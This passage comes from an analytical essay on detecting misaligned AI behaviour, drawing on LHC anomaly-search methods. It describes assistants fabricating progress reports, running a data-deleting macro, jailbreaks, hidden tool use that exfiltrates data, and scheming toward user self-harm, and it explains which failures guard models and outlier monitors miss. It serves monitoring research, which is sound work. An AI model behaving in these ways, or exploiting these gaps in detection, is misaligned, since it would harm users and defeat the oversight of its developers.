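To measure what the search could have found, they added simulated signals to the real data and repeated the training. For some masses, the search was up to ten times more sensitive than an ordinary search that didn't use the jets' masses. For other signals, such as a 5 TeV particle that decays into two 80 GeV particles, the network failed to pick out the signal and the search did worse than earlier ones. Background was more common at those low jet masses, so the signal stood out less in the training data. A dedicated search for pairs of W or Z bosons was also more sensitive to them, but it couldn't detect decays into particles of other masses.

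Because the network depends on the data, measuring its sensitivity to each new signal requires retraining it. Nachman estimates that the published limits required training about 10,000 networks.

### Looking where conversations go badly

AI developers have no mass spectrum to divide into windows, so they need another way to find a sample rich in failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, used the mood of ChatGPT users. Reasoning models searched past conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user became more upset or discouraged. The models then judged whether the assistant had done something to cause this, and grouped the problems they found into themes.

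Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. In a third, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. The repetition was annoying, though each offer was harmless by itself.

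A doubling is useful for deciding what to read, but it is a weak signal. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, only 2% of these do. OpenAI relied on the judges to read each conversation and find the violations.

Classification without labels probably wouldn't work well if a developer trained the classifier to separate conversations with worsening mood from the rest. Conversations about grief, debt or broken code often go badly whatever the assistant does, so the ordinary cases in the two samples would differ, and the classifier would learn to recognise those subjects.

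The judges had no list of failures to look for, and they found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. But a search based on mood will tend to miss failures that please the user, such as flattery, and failures that the user never discovers, such as hidden sabotage. The judges also have to recognise a problem when they read it, and Sheahan found that more capable judges did this better, as measured against labels from human experts.

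### Comparing one model version with another

Sheahan also compared the problems that the judges found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but its problems more often involved its tone, which was less colloquial. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 at following instructions and at honesty. These differences matched public feedback and OpenAI's own tests, so they are a good check on the judges, much as rediscovering the top quark is a check on an anomaly search in physics. They don't show that the judges would detect a change nobody expected.

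Two versions of a model usually serve different users at different times, which raises the homework problem again. A developer can remove that difference by giving both versions the same prompts. But the new version's ordinary replies will also differ in harmless ways, and may be shorter or warmer in tone. With enough transcripts, a test such as the New Physics Learning Machine would nearly always detect a difference. Someone would still have to work out what changed and whether it matters, which is easier from written themes like those the judges produced than from a single test statistic.

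It helps to compare a model before and after a particular training run, and to measure how much harmless training changes it. Chen and colleagues did both with models' answers when they built their forecasting benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after training, and Karvonen and colleagues did the same with their activation oracle.

Averaging many transcripts can reveal a change too small to detect reliably in any one of them. Suppose that, in the 100-dimensional example, training shifts every transcript by 0.1 in an unknown direction. Even a detector aimed in exactly the right direction would flag only 1.3% of the shifted transcripts, compared with 1% of the original ones. But if the developer averages 10,000 transcripts from each version, the noise in the difference between the averages falls to about 0.014 per dimension. The shift is then about seven times the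 noise in each dimension, and the chi-square test detects it 75% of the time, even though the direction is unknown.

The method is much less sensitive when only a few transcripts are misaligned. The next table shows how many transcripts the same test needs from each version for a 75% chance of detection. It assumes that each misaligned transcript is shifted by 3, as in the original example, and that the others are unchanged.

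| Misaligned share in the new version | Transcripts needed from each version | Misaligned transcripts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 110 |
| 1% | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 11 million | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 billion | 110,000 |

Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the developer needs a hundred times as many transcripts, and the model produces ten times as many misaligned transcripts before the test detects the failure. A classifier that first discards most of the ordinary transcripts could do better than a simple average, but it also needs enough misaligned transcripts to learn from, as the CATHODE results showed.

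The calculation also assumes that nothing else has changed, but harmless training shifts the averages too, and the chi-square test doesn't distinguish between the causes. Results on model organisms may also be too optimistic, because narrow fine-tuning leaves detectable traces.

### Failures that happen only once

None of these comparisons can reliably catch a single decisive act. If a model sabotages one task in a million, the sabotage adds one case to a count that may vary by hundreds. Even if the act looks unusual, a learned test may miss it. Amram and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio for such a case should in theory be enormous, but may be hard for a network to learn from one example. The ATLAS precaution makes this worse. Under it, a network can't flag an event it was trained on, so a network that could flag a lone event has had no example of it to learn from.

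Population comparisons suit failures that cause harm through repetition, such as flattery, careless work or small false claims, because a developer can still act after the first thousand cases. If a model behaves well until it has one valuable opportunity to misbehave, the developer has no earlier cases to count. A comparison between versions could still give some warning if the model shows the same disposition in smaller ways during ordinary work. Otherwise, the developer has to catch the act with a detector that judges one transcript at a time.

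## Combining known failures with a search for the unfamiliar

A developer can combine a detector trained on known failures with an outlier search by adding an outlier score to the trained detector's score. Alternatively, the developer can use the known failures to learn which features of a transcript matter, then search for outliers in those features alone.

### Sharing one false-alarm budget

In the 100-dimensional example, suppose the developer runs both a detector for a known failure and the chi-square test, and flags a transcript if either one flags it. Each is set to a false-positive rate of 0.5% to keep the total at 1%. The table shows recall on the known failure and on a new failure at right angles to it, which is either as subtle as the known one (a shift of 3) or much more obvious (a shift of 7).

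| Detector | Known failure, shift 3 | New failure, shift 3 | New failure, shift 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed detector alone | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| Chi-square test alone | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| Both, at half the rate each | 67% | 3% | 66% |

The developer gives up 8 points of recall on the known failure. This tradeoff is worthwhile if new failures are blatant, but it has almost no benefit if they are subtle.

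Flagging whatever either detector flags is one of several ways to combine their scores. *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC* (2020) rescales each score so that 0.99 means "more unusual than 99% of ordinary events", then tries four rules: taking the larger score, the smaller score, the product or the average. *Rare and Different* (2021) applies the same four rules to other outlier detectors.

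Taking the larger of two detector scores catches different failures than averaging them. With two independent scores and a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 0.995 for the larger score and about 0.93 for the average. A transcript that scores 0.996 and 0.60 is flagged by the larger score but not by the average, which is 0.80. A transcript that scores 0.93 and 0.94 is flagged only by the average. Taking the larger score therefore works better for failures that only one detector can pick up, while averaging works better for failures that both detectors score as mildly suspicious.

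### The MOOD benchmark

The false reports about function calls described earlier come from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for testing this kind of combination on language models. Feng and colleagues released it in May 2026. They trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They built this set by taking prompts from an existing safety dataset, having a language model reply with a chosen level of harmful intent, and having another model judge how harmful each reply really was.

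They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this set. Four of them involve unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which trick a model into helping with a harmful request, for example by encoding it
- deception about missing or failed tools
- hidden tool use, as when an assistant checks whether 17 is prime and secretly emails the user's data to someone
- code with security holes

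The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies: scheming, extreme sycophancy, and advice meant to control the user. The scheming is easy to spot. In one example, the assistant states in its visible reasoning that it wants to steer an angry driver towards self-harm without being obvious about it.

To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each one in samples of the training data. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and they attributed most of these to the model's mistakes. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling advice. The guard models also did best on that failure, so it may be the least novel of the seven.

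For the outlier scores, they used perplexity, from a model trained on safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations. The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations, so the weight doesn't depend on any held-out failure. At a false-positive rate of 1% on safe, familiar conversations, recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B was as follows:

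| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
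| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight, including the familiar harm. On the held-out failures alone, the starting point is lower but the gain is slightly larger, at about 8 points.

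That gain is modest. The guard model alone reached an average of 44.1% when allowed to flag 2% of ordinary conversations, so adding both outlier scores helped about as much as doubling the allowed false-alarm rate. At a stricter limit of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the average by less than 2 points.

Nearly all of the improvement came on failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. On false reports about tools, such as the to-do list example, adding both scores raised detections only from about nine to about ten. Using a weighted sum may be part of the reason, since it favours cases that look somewhat suspicious on both scores. But neither outlier score seems to have detected many of these failures.

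Perplexity probably detects sycophancy better than tool deception because sycophantic replies contain many surprising words, while a false report about a tool contains only a few, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them. The results for Mahalanobis distance are harder to interpret. In a plot of activations from a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. The tool-deception and insecure-code sets lay furthest from that line and had the largest relative gains from adding Mahalanobis distance. In absolute terms, though, recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

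The choice of activations also mattered. Using the guard model's last-layer activations at the last word gave 44.8%, while the five alternatives gave 39.3% to 40.6%. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the held-out failures themselves, so the 44.8% may be somewhat too high.

On five of the six base models Feng and colleagues tried, adding both outlier scores raised the average by 5.3 to 7.5 points. The smallest Qwen model with both scores (36.7%) slightly beat a guard model about 20 times larger without them (36.0%). The sixth model, Gemma 2 27B, gained only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect that they trained it with unsuitable settings.

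### Ensembles and instruction-tuned monitors

An ensemble of five guard models did worse. It used the highest suspicion score from any of the five and averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model. The five had nearly the same training and their scores were highly correlated, so there was little disagreement to exploit.

Feng and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned monitors, which are language models trained to follow general instructions, without specialised safety data, and then given a written set of principles. One prompt asked the monitor to rate from 0 to 100 how well a conversation followed the principles, and another asked how certain it was. The ratings caught 18.2% of failures on average, and only half of the familiar harm. The monitor occasionally gave a safe conversation a very low rating, which forced the threshold so low that many real failures passed. With the other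 five base models, the ratings caught nothing, probably for a similar reason.

Still, the Gemma 2 9B monitor caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other method built on that model. Adding its uncertainty to the guard model's score raised the average from 38.8% to 41.2%. A monitor that reads written principles may catch some failures that guard models and outlier scores both miss, but like the prompted reasoning models discussed earlier, it needs better-graded scores.

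### Would more varied training do the same job?

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and perhaps that variety is enough by itself. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out sets to the training data and trained new guard models.

Some of the seven sets resemble each other. Training on one kind of tool deception helps detect the other, but that is weak evidence that it would help with truly new failures. The experiment therefore compared two arrangements. In the "union", six guard models were each trained with a different one of the other held-out sets added, and a failure counted as caught if any of the six flagged it. In "all-but-one", a single guard model was trained on all six sets together. Both arrangements can benefit from a related set, so if all-but-one does better, the variety itself has probably helped.

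| Kind of failure | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

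Varied data helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, but elsewhere it made little difference or hurt slightly. It also didn't help reliably across models. With Qwen2.5 32B, recall on missing tools was 27.8% for the union but 7.3% for all-but-one. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

That conclusion seems right, but the test is less fair to varied training than it looks. Each of the six models in the union can flag its own 1% of ordinary conversations, so the union may raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single model it is compared with. The single model also averaged 51.8% on the held-out failures, well above the 39.2% from adding outlier scores to the original guard model. Some of this advantage comes from training on sets related to the held-out failures, and a developer can't count on having examples related to the true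 failure. Outlier scores did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% against 61.2%. On this evidence, a developer with examples of more failures should train on them first and then add outlier scores.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to ordinary conversations like those in the training data. To test unfamiliar but harmless conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe ones into Swahili.

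| Detector | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With instruction-tuned uncertainty | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance gave the largest gain of any single addition, but it flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data that define normal activations cut the share flagged to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

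Suppose a service has 100,000 harmless conversations a day, of which 1,000 are in Swahili. The detector flags about 990 of the familiar conversations and 984 of the Swahili ones, so 1% of the traffic doubles the false alarms. After the 20 examples, the Swahili conversations add only about 76. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove false alarms this way, which seems fair for a language. But somebody first has to read the alarms and recognise the pattern, and then do the same for the next unfamiliar topic or tool. A reviewer might also add a harmful conversation to the normal data because they didn't see what was wrong with it.

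### Letting known signals choose where to look

The other approach uses the hypotheses to narrow the search itself. In the 100-dimensional example with ten candidate directions, the developer could run the chi-square test on just those ten directions and ignore the other 90. With a shift of 3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is as follows:

| Detector | One of the ten candidates | An equal blend of all ten | A failure unrelated to the ten |
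|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the ten candidates | 47% | 15% | 1% |
| Chi-square test on the ten directions | 26% | 26% | 1% |
| Chi-square test on all 100 directions | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The narrowed search is less sensitive than the scan to failures on the list, but it is much better at detecting new combinations of known features. It can't find a failure that shares no features with those on the list.

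In *Quasi Anomalous Knowledge*, Park, Rankin and colleagues (2020) proposed QUAK, a version of this for the collider. They train one autoencoder on background events and a separate one on each hypothesised signal, so each event has one reconstruction error per autoencoder. An ordinary event has a low background error and a high signal error. An event of interest has a high background error and a low signal error, because it is unlike the background and somewhat like a proposed particle. An instrument fault usually has high errors on both, so physicists can set it aside, which they can't do with an ordinary outlier search.

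The hypothesised signals can help even when they are wrong. In one test, Park and colleagues looked for particles that produce three-prong jets. Adding an autoencoder trained on two-prong signals gave much of the improvement over a background autoencoder alone, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on the same two-prong signal did extremely poorly on the three-prong one. The hypothesised signals also helped them choose the network's settings, which there is no good way to do in a purely unsupervised search.

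They also applied QUAK to the first black box from the LHC Olympics and found an excess of more than 5 sigma at the correct mass. This was a fairly easy test, because the contents of the box were already known and the hypothesised signal had the same two-prong structure as the hidden one.

*Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024), a paper from the CMS experiment, measured more directly how much sensitivity drops when the true signal is missing from training. CMS physicists trained QUAK on a broad pool of simulated signals, then removed one signal and tested for it. Sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%. The guard models' performance dropped much more on held-out failures, but the signals left in the QUAK pool were probably more similar to the one removed.

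An AI developer could build something similar from model organisms. A harmless Swahili conversation would differ from both the normal data and the known failures, so the detector could ignore it. But a completely new kind of misalignment would also differ from the known failures, so the detector would discard it too.

### Learning a smaller space

*Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* uses hypothesised signals at an earlier stage, to compress the data. Each collision starts as more than 130 numbers describing jets, electrons, muons and missing momentum, too many for a density model to handle well. A neural network reduces them to six. The researchers train it on simulated events from the Standard Model and from eight groups of proposed new physics, using a contrastive loss. For two events $i$ and $p$ from the same process, the loss is

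$$-\log \frac{e^{Z_i\cdot Z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{Z_i\cdot Z_a/\tau}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's output for event $i$, the sum runs over every other event in the training batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when an event's output is more similar to the outputs of events from the same process than to those of other events, so training groups the events from each process into a cluster. A second term keeps the clusters close to bell curves, which are easy to model. The researchers then run CATHODE, the population comparison described earlier, on the six numbers.

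They tested the method with different amounts of knowledge about the true signal:

- With the signal in the training pool, the method worked best. In one case it multiplied the significance of a 1-sigma signal by 9.8.
- With the same kind of particle in the pool but at other masses, it did nearly as well. For one particle at 400 GeV, a network trained only on background events missed the signal entirely.
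- With the whole kind of signal left out, it did worse, but still beat the background-only network for most signals.

For three signals, neither the network trained without the signal's group nor the background-only network reached 3 sigma. For one of these, including the signal in the pool still wasn't enough to reach it. So hypotheses can improve a search for things they don't describe, but the benefit depends on shared features, as it does for a mixed detector.

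These results all come from simulations, and the researchers warn that differences between simulated and real data could distort the six numbers. A network trained on model organisms might similarly keep traces of the training recipe and discard features that matter in a real failure.

### Five searches at CMS

In *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the CMS Collaboration also compares the five methods it used to search real collisions for a heavy particle that decays into two unusual jets: an autoencoder, CWoLa Hunting, CATHODE, QUAK and Tag N' Train. Tag N' Train is itself a combination that uses an autoencoder to find events in which one jet looks unusual, then trains a classifier without labels on the other jet.

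None of the five methods found an excess above 3 sigma in the real data. To measure what the methods could have found, the physicists added simulated signals to simulated background and repeated the whole analysis. On both main test signals, all five did better than a search with no selection, but no single method was best on both. A version of QUAK trained on the exact signal did better than all five.

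The methods also tended to pick out different events. At a false-positive rate of 1%, CATHODE and QUAK each caught about half of a two-prong signal, Tag N' Train nearly 40%, the autoencoder 12%, and CWoLa Hunting almost none. But *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* reports that CWoLa Hunting needed the least signal to make a discovery when one jet had four prongs and the other had two. On a three-prong signal, each method caught between 20% and 40% of the events, with little overlap between the events caught. Most correlations between the methods' scores were low. The highest were around 0.6, between methods that shared inputs or analyzed both jets together.

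But running five detectors doesn't help with a failure that all five tend to miss, and these five were all weak on signals in which only one of the two jets was unusual. For a 3 TeV particle that produces such a signal, even the best method set limits two to three times weaker than a search with no selection.

As a check on real data, the physicists treated the top quark as unknown. They adapted the weakly supervised approach to look for pairs of similar jets in a sample where about 1% of events contained top quarks. Without labelled examples, the classifier separated out a top-quark signal with a rough significance of more than 10 sigma. The best version's improvement in significance was only about 15% smaller than that of a classifier trained on labelled top quarks. The most anomalous jets had three prongs, signs of a bottom quark and roughly the top quark's mass, so a physicist could have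 worked out what they were. The classifier failed to find the top quark when the physicists chose a mass window that didn't fit it well. The check also covered only one of the approaches, on a signal far more common than most new particles would be.

### When another detector is worth its alarms

Low correlation between detectors is the main argument for running several, but if they also disagree about ordinary cases, their false alarms add up. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag 4.9% of ordinary transcripts. To keep the total at 1%, each detector's rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, and the correctly aimed detector in the 100-dimensional example would then catch 55% of the failures it targets instead of 75%. Highly correlated detectors avoid this problem but add little, as happened with the ensemble of guard models.

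An extra detector is therefore most useful if it catches failures that the others miss and adds few false alarms. Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, including unfamiliar but harmless traffic. They can only estimate how many extra failures the detector would catch, by leaving known kinds of failure out of training, as MOOD does. Those estimates support adding an outlier score to catch jailbreaks and scheming, but give little reason to expect it to catch deception about tools.

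The budget can be split unequally, and different alarms can get different responses. CMS now runs two outlier detectors that help decide, within a few microseconds, which collisions to record. Vami reports that the detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024, but the events that no other selection would have kept made up less than 1% of the total rate at that stage. A developer could set a similar limit on transcripts that only the outlier detector flags, and send them to a reviewer instead of blocking them automatically.

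## False alarms, thresholds and what goes undetected

Reviewing flagged transcripts works only if people have time to read them. Suppose a service handles a million transcripts a day, of which ten are misaligned. Its detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45%, roughly the average for the best combination in the MOOD benchmark. Each day the detector flags about 10,000 ordinary transcripts and four or five misaligned ones. At five minutes per transcript, reading them all would take more than 100 people eight hours.

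A flag is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that a transcript is misaligned:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \text{odds before}$$

Here, a flag raises the odds of misalignment 45-fold, from 1:100,000 to about 1:2,200, so nearly every flag is still a false alarm.

### Setting the threshold from the review budget

When nearly all flags are false alarms, the number of transcripts people can read determines the false-positive rate they can accept. A team that can read 1,000 transcripts out of a million needs a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

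The next table shows how much this reduces recall. It assumes bell-shaped scores, as in the earlier 100-dimensional example, and a shift of 2.2, which gives 45% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Transcripts read a day | False-positive rate | Recall | Misaligned transcripts found a day | Transcripts read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 82% | 8.2 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 45% | 4.5 | 2,200 |
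| 1,000 | 0.1% | 19% | 1.9 | 530 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 6% | 0.6 | 155 |

With a stricter threshold, reviewers find more real cases per hour of reading, but the detector misses more of them overall. That may be acceptable if the failure keeps happening and the developer mainly needs to find out that it exists. If all ten daily cases have the same cause, a team that reads 100 transcripts a day has a 99% chance of seeing at least one within a week. But if the detector can't distinguish that failure from ordinary transcripts, so that its recall is no better than the false-positive rate of 0.01%, the team would wait almost three years on average to see the first case.

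A slower, more accurate detector can also check the flags before people do. Suppose it keeps 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms among the 10,000 flags. Reviewers then get about 200 transcripts a day, including three or four real cases. If the first detector were used alone, with a threshold strict enough to flag only 200, they would get about one. The gain depends on the second detector making different mistakes from the first, and the second detector can't recover the 55% of cases that the first one missed.

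### Searching in many places

False alarms also become more likely when a search covers many places or hypotheses. Physicists call this the trials factor or the look-elsewhere effect. In an example from the science blogging site Science 2.0, a physicist sorts events by mass into 50 bins and expects about 100 in each, but one bin has 140. The chance of a count that high in one particular bin is about 1 in 25,000. But the physicist would have been just as excited by an excess in any other bin, so the relevant chance is 50 times larger, or about 1 in 500.

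Those figures come from approximating the counts with a bell curve, which can be inaccurate for small probabilities. The exact distribution for random counts has a heavier upper tail, which raises the chances to about 1 in 11,000 for one bin and 1 in 220 for at least one of the 50.

Running several detectors also increases false alarms. Ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would together flag 9.6% of ordinary transcripts. With a million ordinary transcripts a day, that is 96,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for a single detector.

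Correcting for a search is harder when nobody knows how many places it covered. In *Five sigma revisited*, Lyons (2023) describes an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two of the stones at Stonehenge pointed to an ancient monument in France. The chance of that particular alignment was tiny, but the chance that some pair of stones would point to an ancient monument somewhere in the world is over 50%. Lyons adds that "elsewhere", meaning the other places a chance result could have appeared, has no unique definition. A graduate student might count only their own analysis, while the head of the particle physics laboratory CERN might count every analysis of its collider's data.

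An analyst who looks through transcripts from a new model version faces the same problem. They may notice that the model has become worse at answering tax questions in French. But with 40 topics, 20 languages and five measures of quality, they could have noticed any of 4,000 differences, and about 40 of those would be significant at the 1% level by chance.

Physicists often measure the effect by simulation. They generate many artificial datasets that contain only background, run the whole search on each one and note the largest excess. The global p-value is the share of these datasets with an excess at least as large as the real one, whereas the local p-value applies to one place chosen in advance. A developer could do something similar by pooling transcripts from two model versions, dividing them at random into two groups and repeating the comparison many times. Any difference between random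 groups must be due to chance. The simulated search has to include every choice the analyst was free to make, and those choices aren't always clear. Science 2.0 reports that physicists had no agreed answer on whether to let the width of a bump vary in these simulations, even though this changes the result.

### Why physicists ask for five sigma

Physicists require 5 sigma for a discovery, a level that background alone would reach only about once in 3.5 million tries. The standard is this strict partly because searching in more places raises the chance of a false discovery, which is called the trials factor. At 5 sigma, that chance would still be only about 1 in 3,500 after a search in 1,000 independent places. Another reason is that, as Lyons notes, many effects of 3 or 4 sigma have disappeared as more data arrived.

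The margin also helps with errors that aren't due to chance. If such errors dominate and physicists underestimate them by a factor of two, an ordinary 3-sigma deviation will look like 6 sigma. *Discovery or fluke* (Lyons, 2012) gives an example from searches for dark matter. An experiment that expects 3.1 background events and sees 16 has a 5-sigma excess. But if radioactive contamination could raise the expected background to 4.4, the chance of seeing 16 or more becomes about 100 times larger, because small changes in the background have large effects this far out in the tail.

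The last reason is that physicists consider any particular theory of new physics much less likely than the Standard Model. By the odds formula above, a hypothesis that starts out unlikely can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it.

These reasons vary from case to case, so Lyons argues that using one standard everywhere is unreasonable. It makes little sense to call 5.1 sigma a discovery and 4.9 sigma not. Physicists expect to see pairs of Higgs bosons, so a lower standard should be enough to claim that discovery. An experiment that measures a single quantity, such as the magnetism of the muon, has no trials factor to allow for. A result that passes 5 sigma may still be wrong. A 2022 measurement of the W boson's mass differed from the Standard Model's prediction by 7 sigma, but a later measurement by ATLAS disagreed with the 2022 result. Lyons would prefer physicists to report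 the p-value with the likely sources of error, the trials factor and how surprising the result is.

The standard for ruling something out is much weaker. Physicists usually exclude a hypothesis when the data would be less than 5% likely if it were true, and Lyons suggests that "disfavored" would be a better word. That makes sense when the worst mistake is to announce a particle that doesn't exist. For a developer who wants to show that a model is safe, ruling out a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm. Waiting for 5 sigma before acting on an alarm would therefore be a mistake, since a much weaker signal can justify reading more transcripts. A claim that a model has no hidden goal also needs stronger evidence than a 5% test.

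### The 750 GeV excess

At the end of 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported unexpectedly many pairs of photons with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle that decays into two photons would produce an excess like this. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), from ATLAS, and *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) give these figures, to which the chances for a bell curve are added:

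| Experiment | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma (1 in 21,000) | 2.1 sigma (1 in 56) |
| CMS | 3.4 sigma (1 in 3,000) | 1.6 sigma (1 in 18) |

ATLAS calculated its global figure with simulated background data, allowing for any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and any width up to 10% of the mass. That figure covers only one search. If Amram's count of about 1,000 searches by the collider's experiments is right, about 18 should produce a result this unusual by chance. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* calls a truly global significance hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly.

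There were better reasons to take the excess seriously. Chance excesses in two experiments would be unlikely to fall at the same mass, so the case was stronger than either global figure alone would indicate. ATLAS physicists also checked the events near 750 GeV and found no problem with how they had identified the photons or measured their energy. But the ATLAS data fitted best with a broad bump, about 45 GeV wide, and the CMS data with a narrow one.

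New data settled the question within a year. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), CMS physicists analysed about four times as much data as in 2015 and found no excess near 750 GeV. When they combined all their data, the local significance there fell from 3.4 to 1.9 sigma. *Latest ATLAS results from Run 2* (2016) reports that ATLAS couldn't confirm its excess either. The largest deviation between 700 and 800 GeV in the new ATLAS data was 2.3 sigma, and the global significance was below 1 sigma.

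The new data were a much better test because the physicists now knew where to look. A real particle should have appeared again at 750 GeV, so there was no trials factor for that mass. The largest excess in the new CMS data was at about 620 GeV. Its local significance was up to 2.7 sigma, but its global significance was below 1 sigma because chance can easily produce an excess that large somewhere in a wide mass range.

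### A fixed alarm budget at CMS

Physicists can usually wait for more data, but they have to decide immediately which collisions to record. Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, explains that CMS can store only about 1,000 of the 40 million collisions each second for detailed analysis. A system called the trigger selects them in two stages, with custom hardware first reducing the rate to about 100,000 a second and software then reducing it to the final 1,000.

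The two outlier detectors mentioned earlier, AXOL1TL and CICADA, run in the hardware stage and have to fit within this limit. Physicists therefore decide how many events a second each detector can select, then set its threshold to match. CMS ran AXOL1TL at several thresholds in 2024. The "very tight" one selected about 450 events a second, the "medium" one 1,500 and the "very loose" one 3,800. The medium threshold accepts about one collision in 27,000. For CICADA, *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) gives a medium-threshold allowance of about 150 events a second, counting only events that no other part of the trigger would select.

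According to Gandrakota, CMS stores a minimal record of events that pass the middle threshold and fully reconstructs only those that pass the very tight one. An AI developer could similarly save a short summary of many mildly unusual transcripts and have a person review the few most unusual ones.

The hardware stage also has 141 purpose-built selections. Event counts from CMS show how many of AXOL1TL's events in 2024 passed none of the others:

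| AXOL1TL threshold | Events selected | Selected by nothing else | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.2 billion | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2.6 billion | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 0.9 billion | 48 million | 5% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the very tight one cuts the total by a factor of four, but it cuts the events that nothing else would have saved by a factor of 15. The most extreme scores go largely to events that CMS would have kept anyway. The likely reason, according to *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), is that both detectors favour collisions with many particles and a lot of energy, which the ordinary selections are good at catching. A strict threshold on an outlier detector for transcripts could likewise leave mostly cases that the trained detectors already flag. This is another reason to set aside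 a separate budget for transcripts that only the outlier detector flags.

Thresholds also need maintenance. The CMS note warns that changes in the beams or instruments can shift the scores, so physicists have to monitor the detectors and retrain them periodically. Until then, setting thresholds by rate protects the rest of the system. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) demonstrates software that adjusts thresholds automatically as conditions change.

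This kind of adjustment could hide the change that matters to an AI developer. If a new model version produces twice as many strange transcripts, a threshold that keeps the alarm rate constant will rise, and reviewers will see the same number of alarms as before. The developer should therefore also track the threshold itself, or count how many transcripts pass a second, fixed threshold.

Both experiments introduced their detectors cautiously. CMS first ran AXOL1TL on a copy of the trigger hardware, which received live data but didn't control what CMS recorded. The first ATLAS anomaly trigger selects one event a second in hardware and one every ten seconds in software, with eventual targets of 500 and 10 a second (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*). A developer can likewise run a new detector silently for a few weeks and count its false alarms before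 anyone has to respond to them.

### Blind analysis and held-out data

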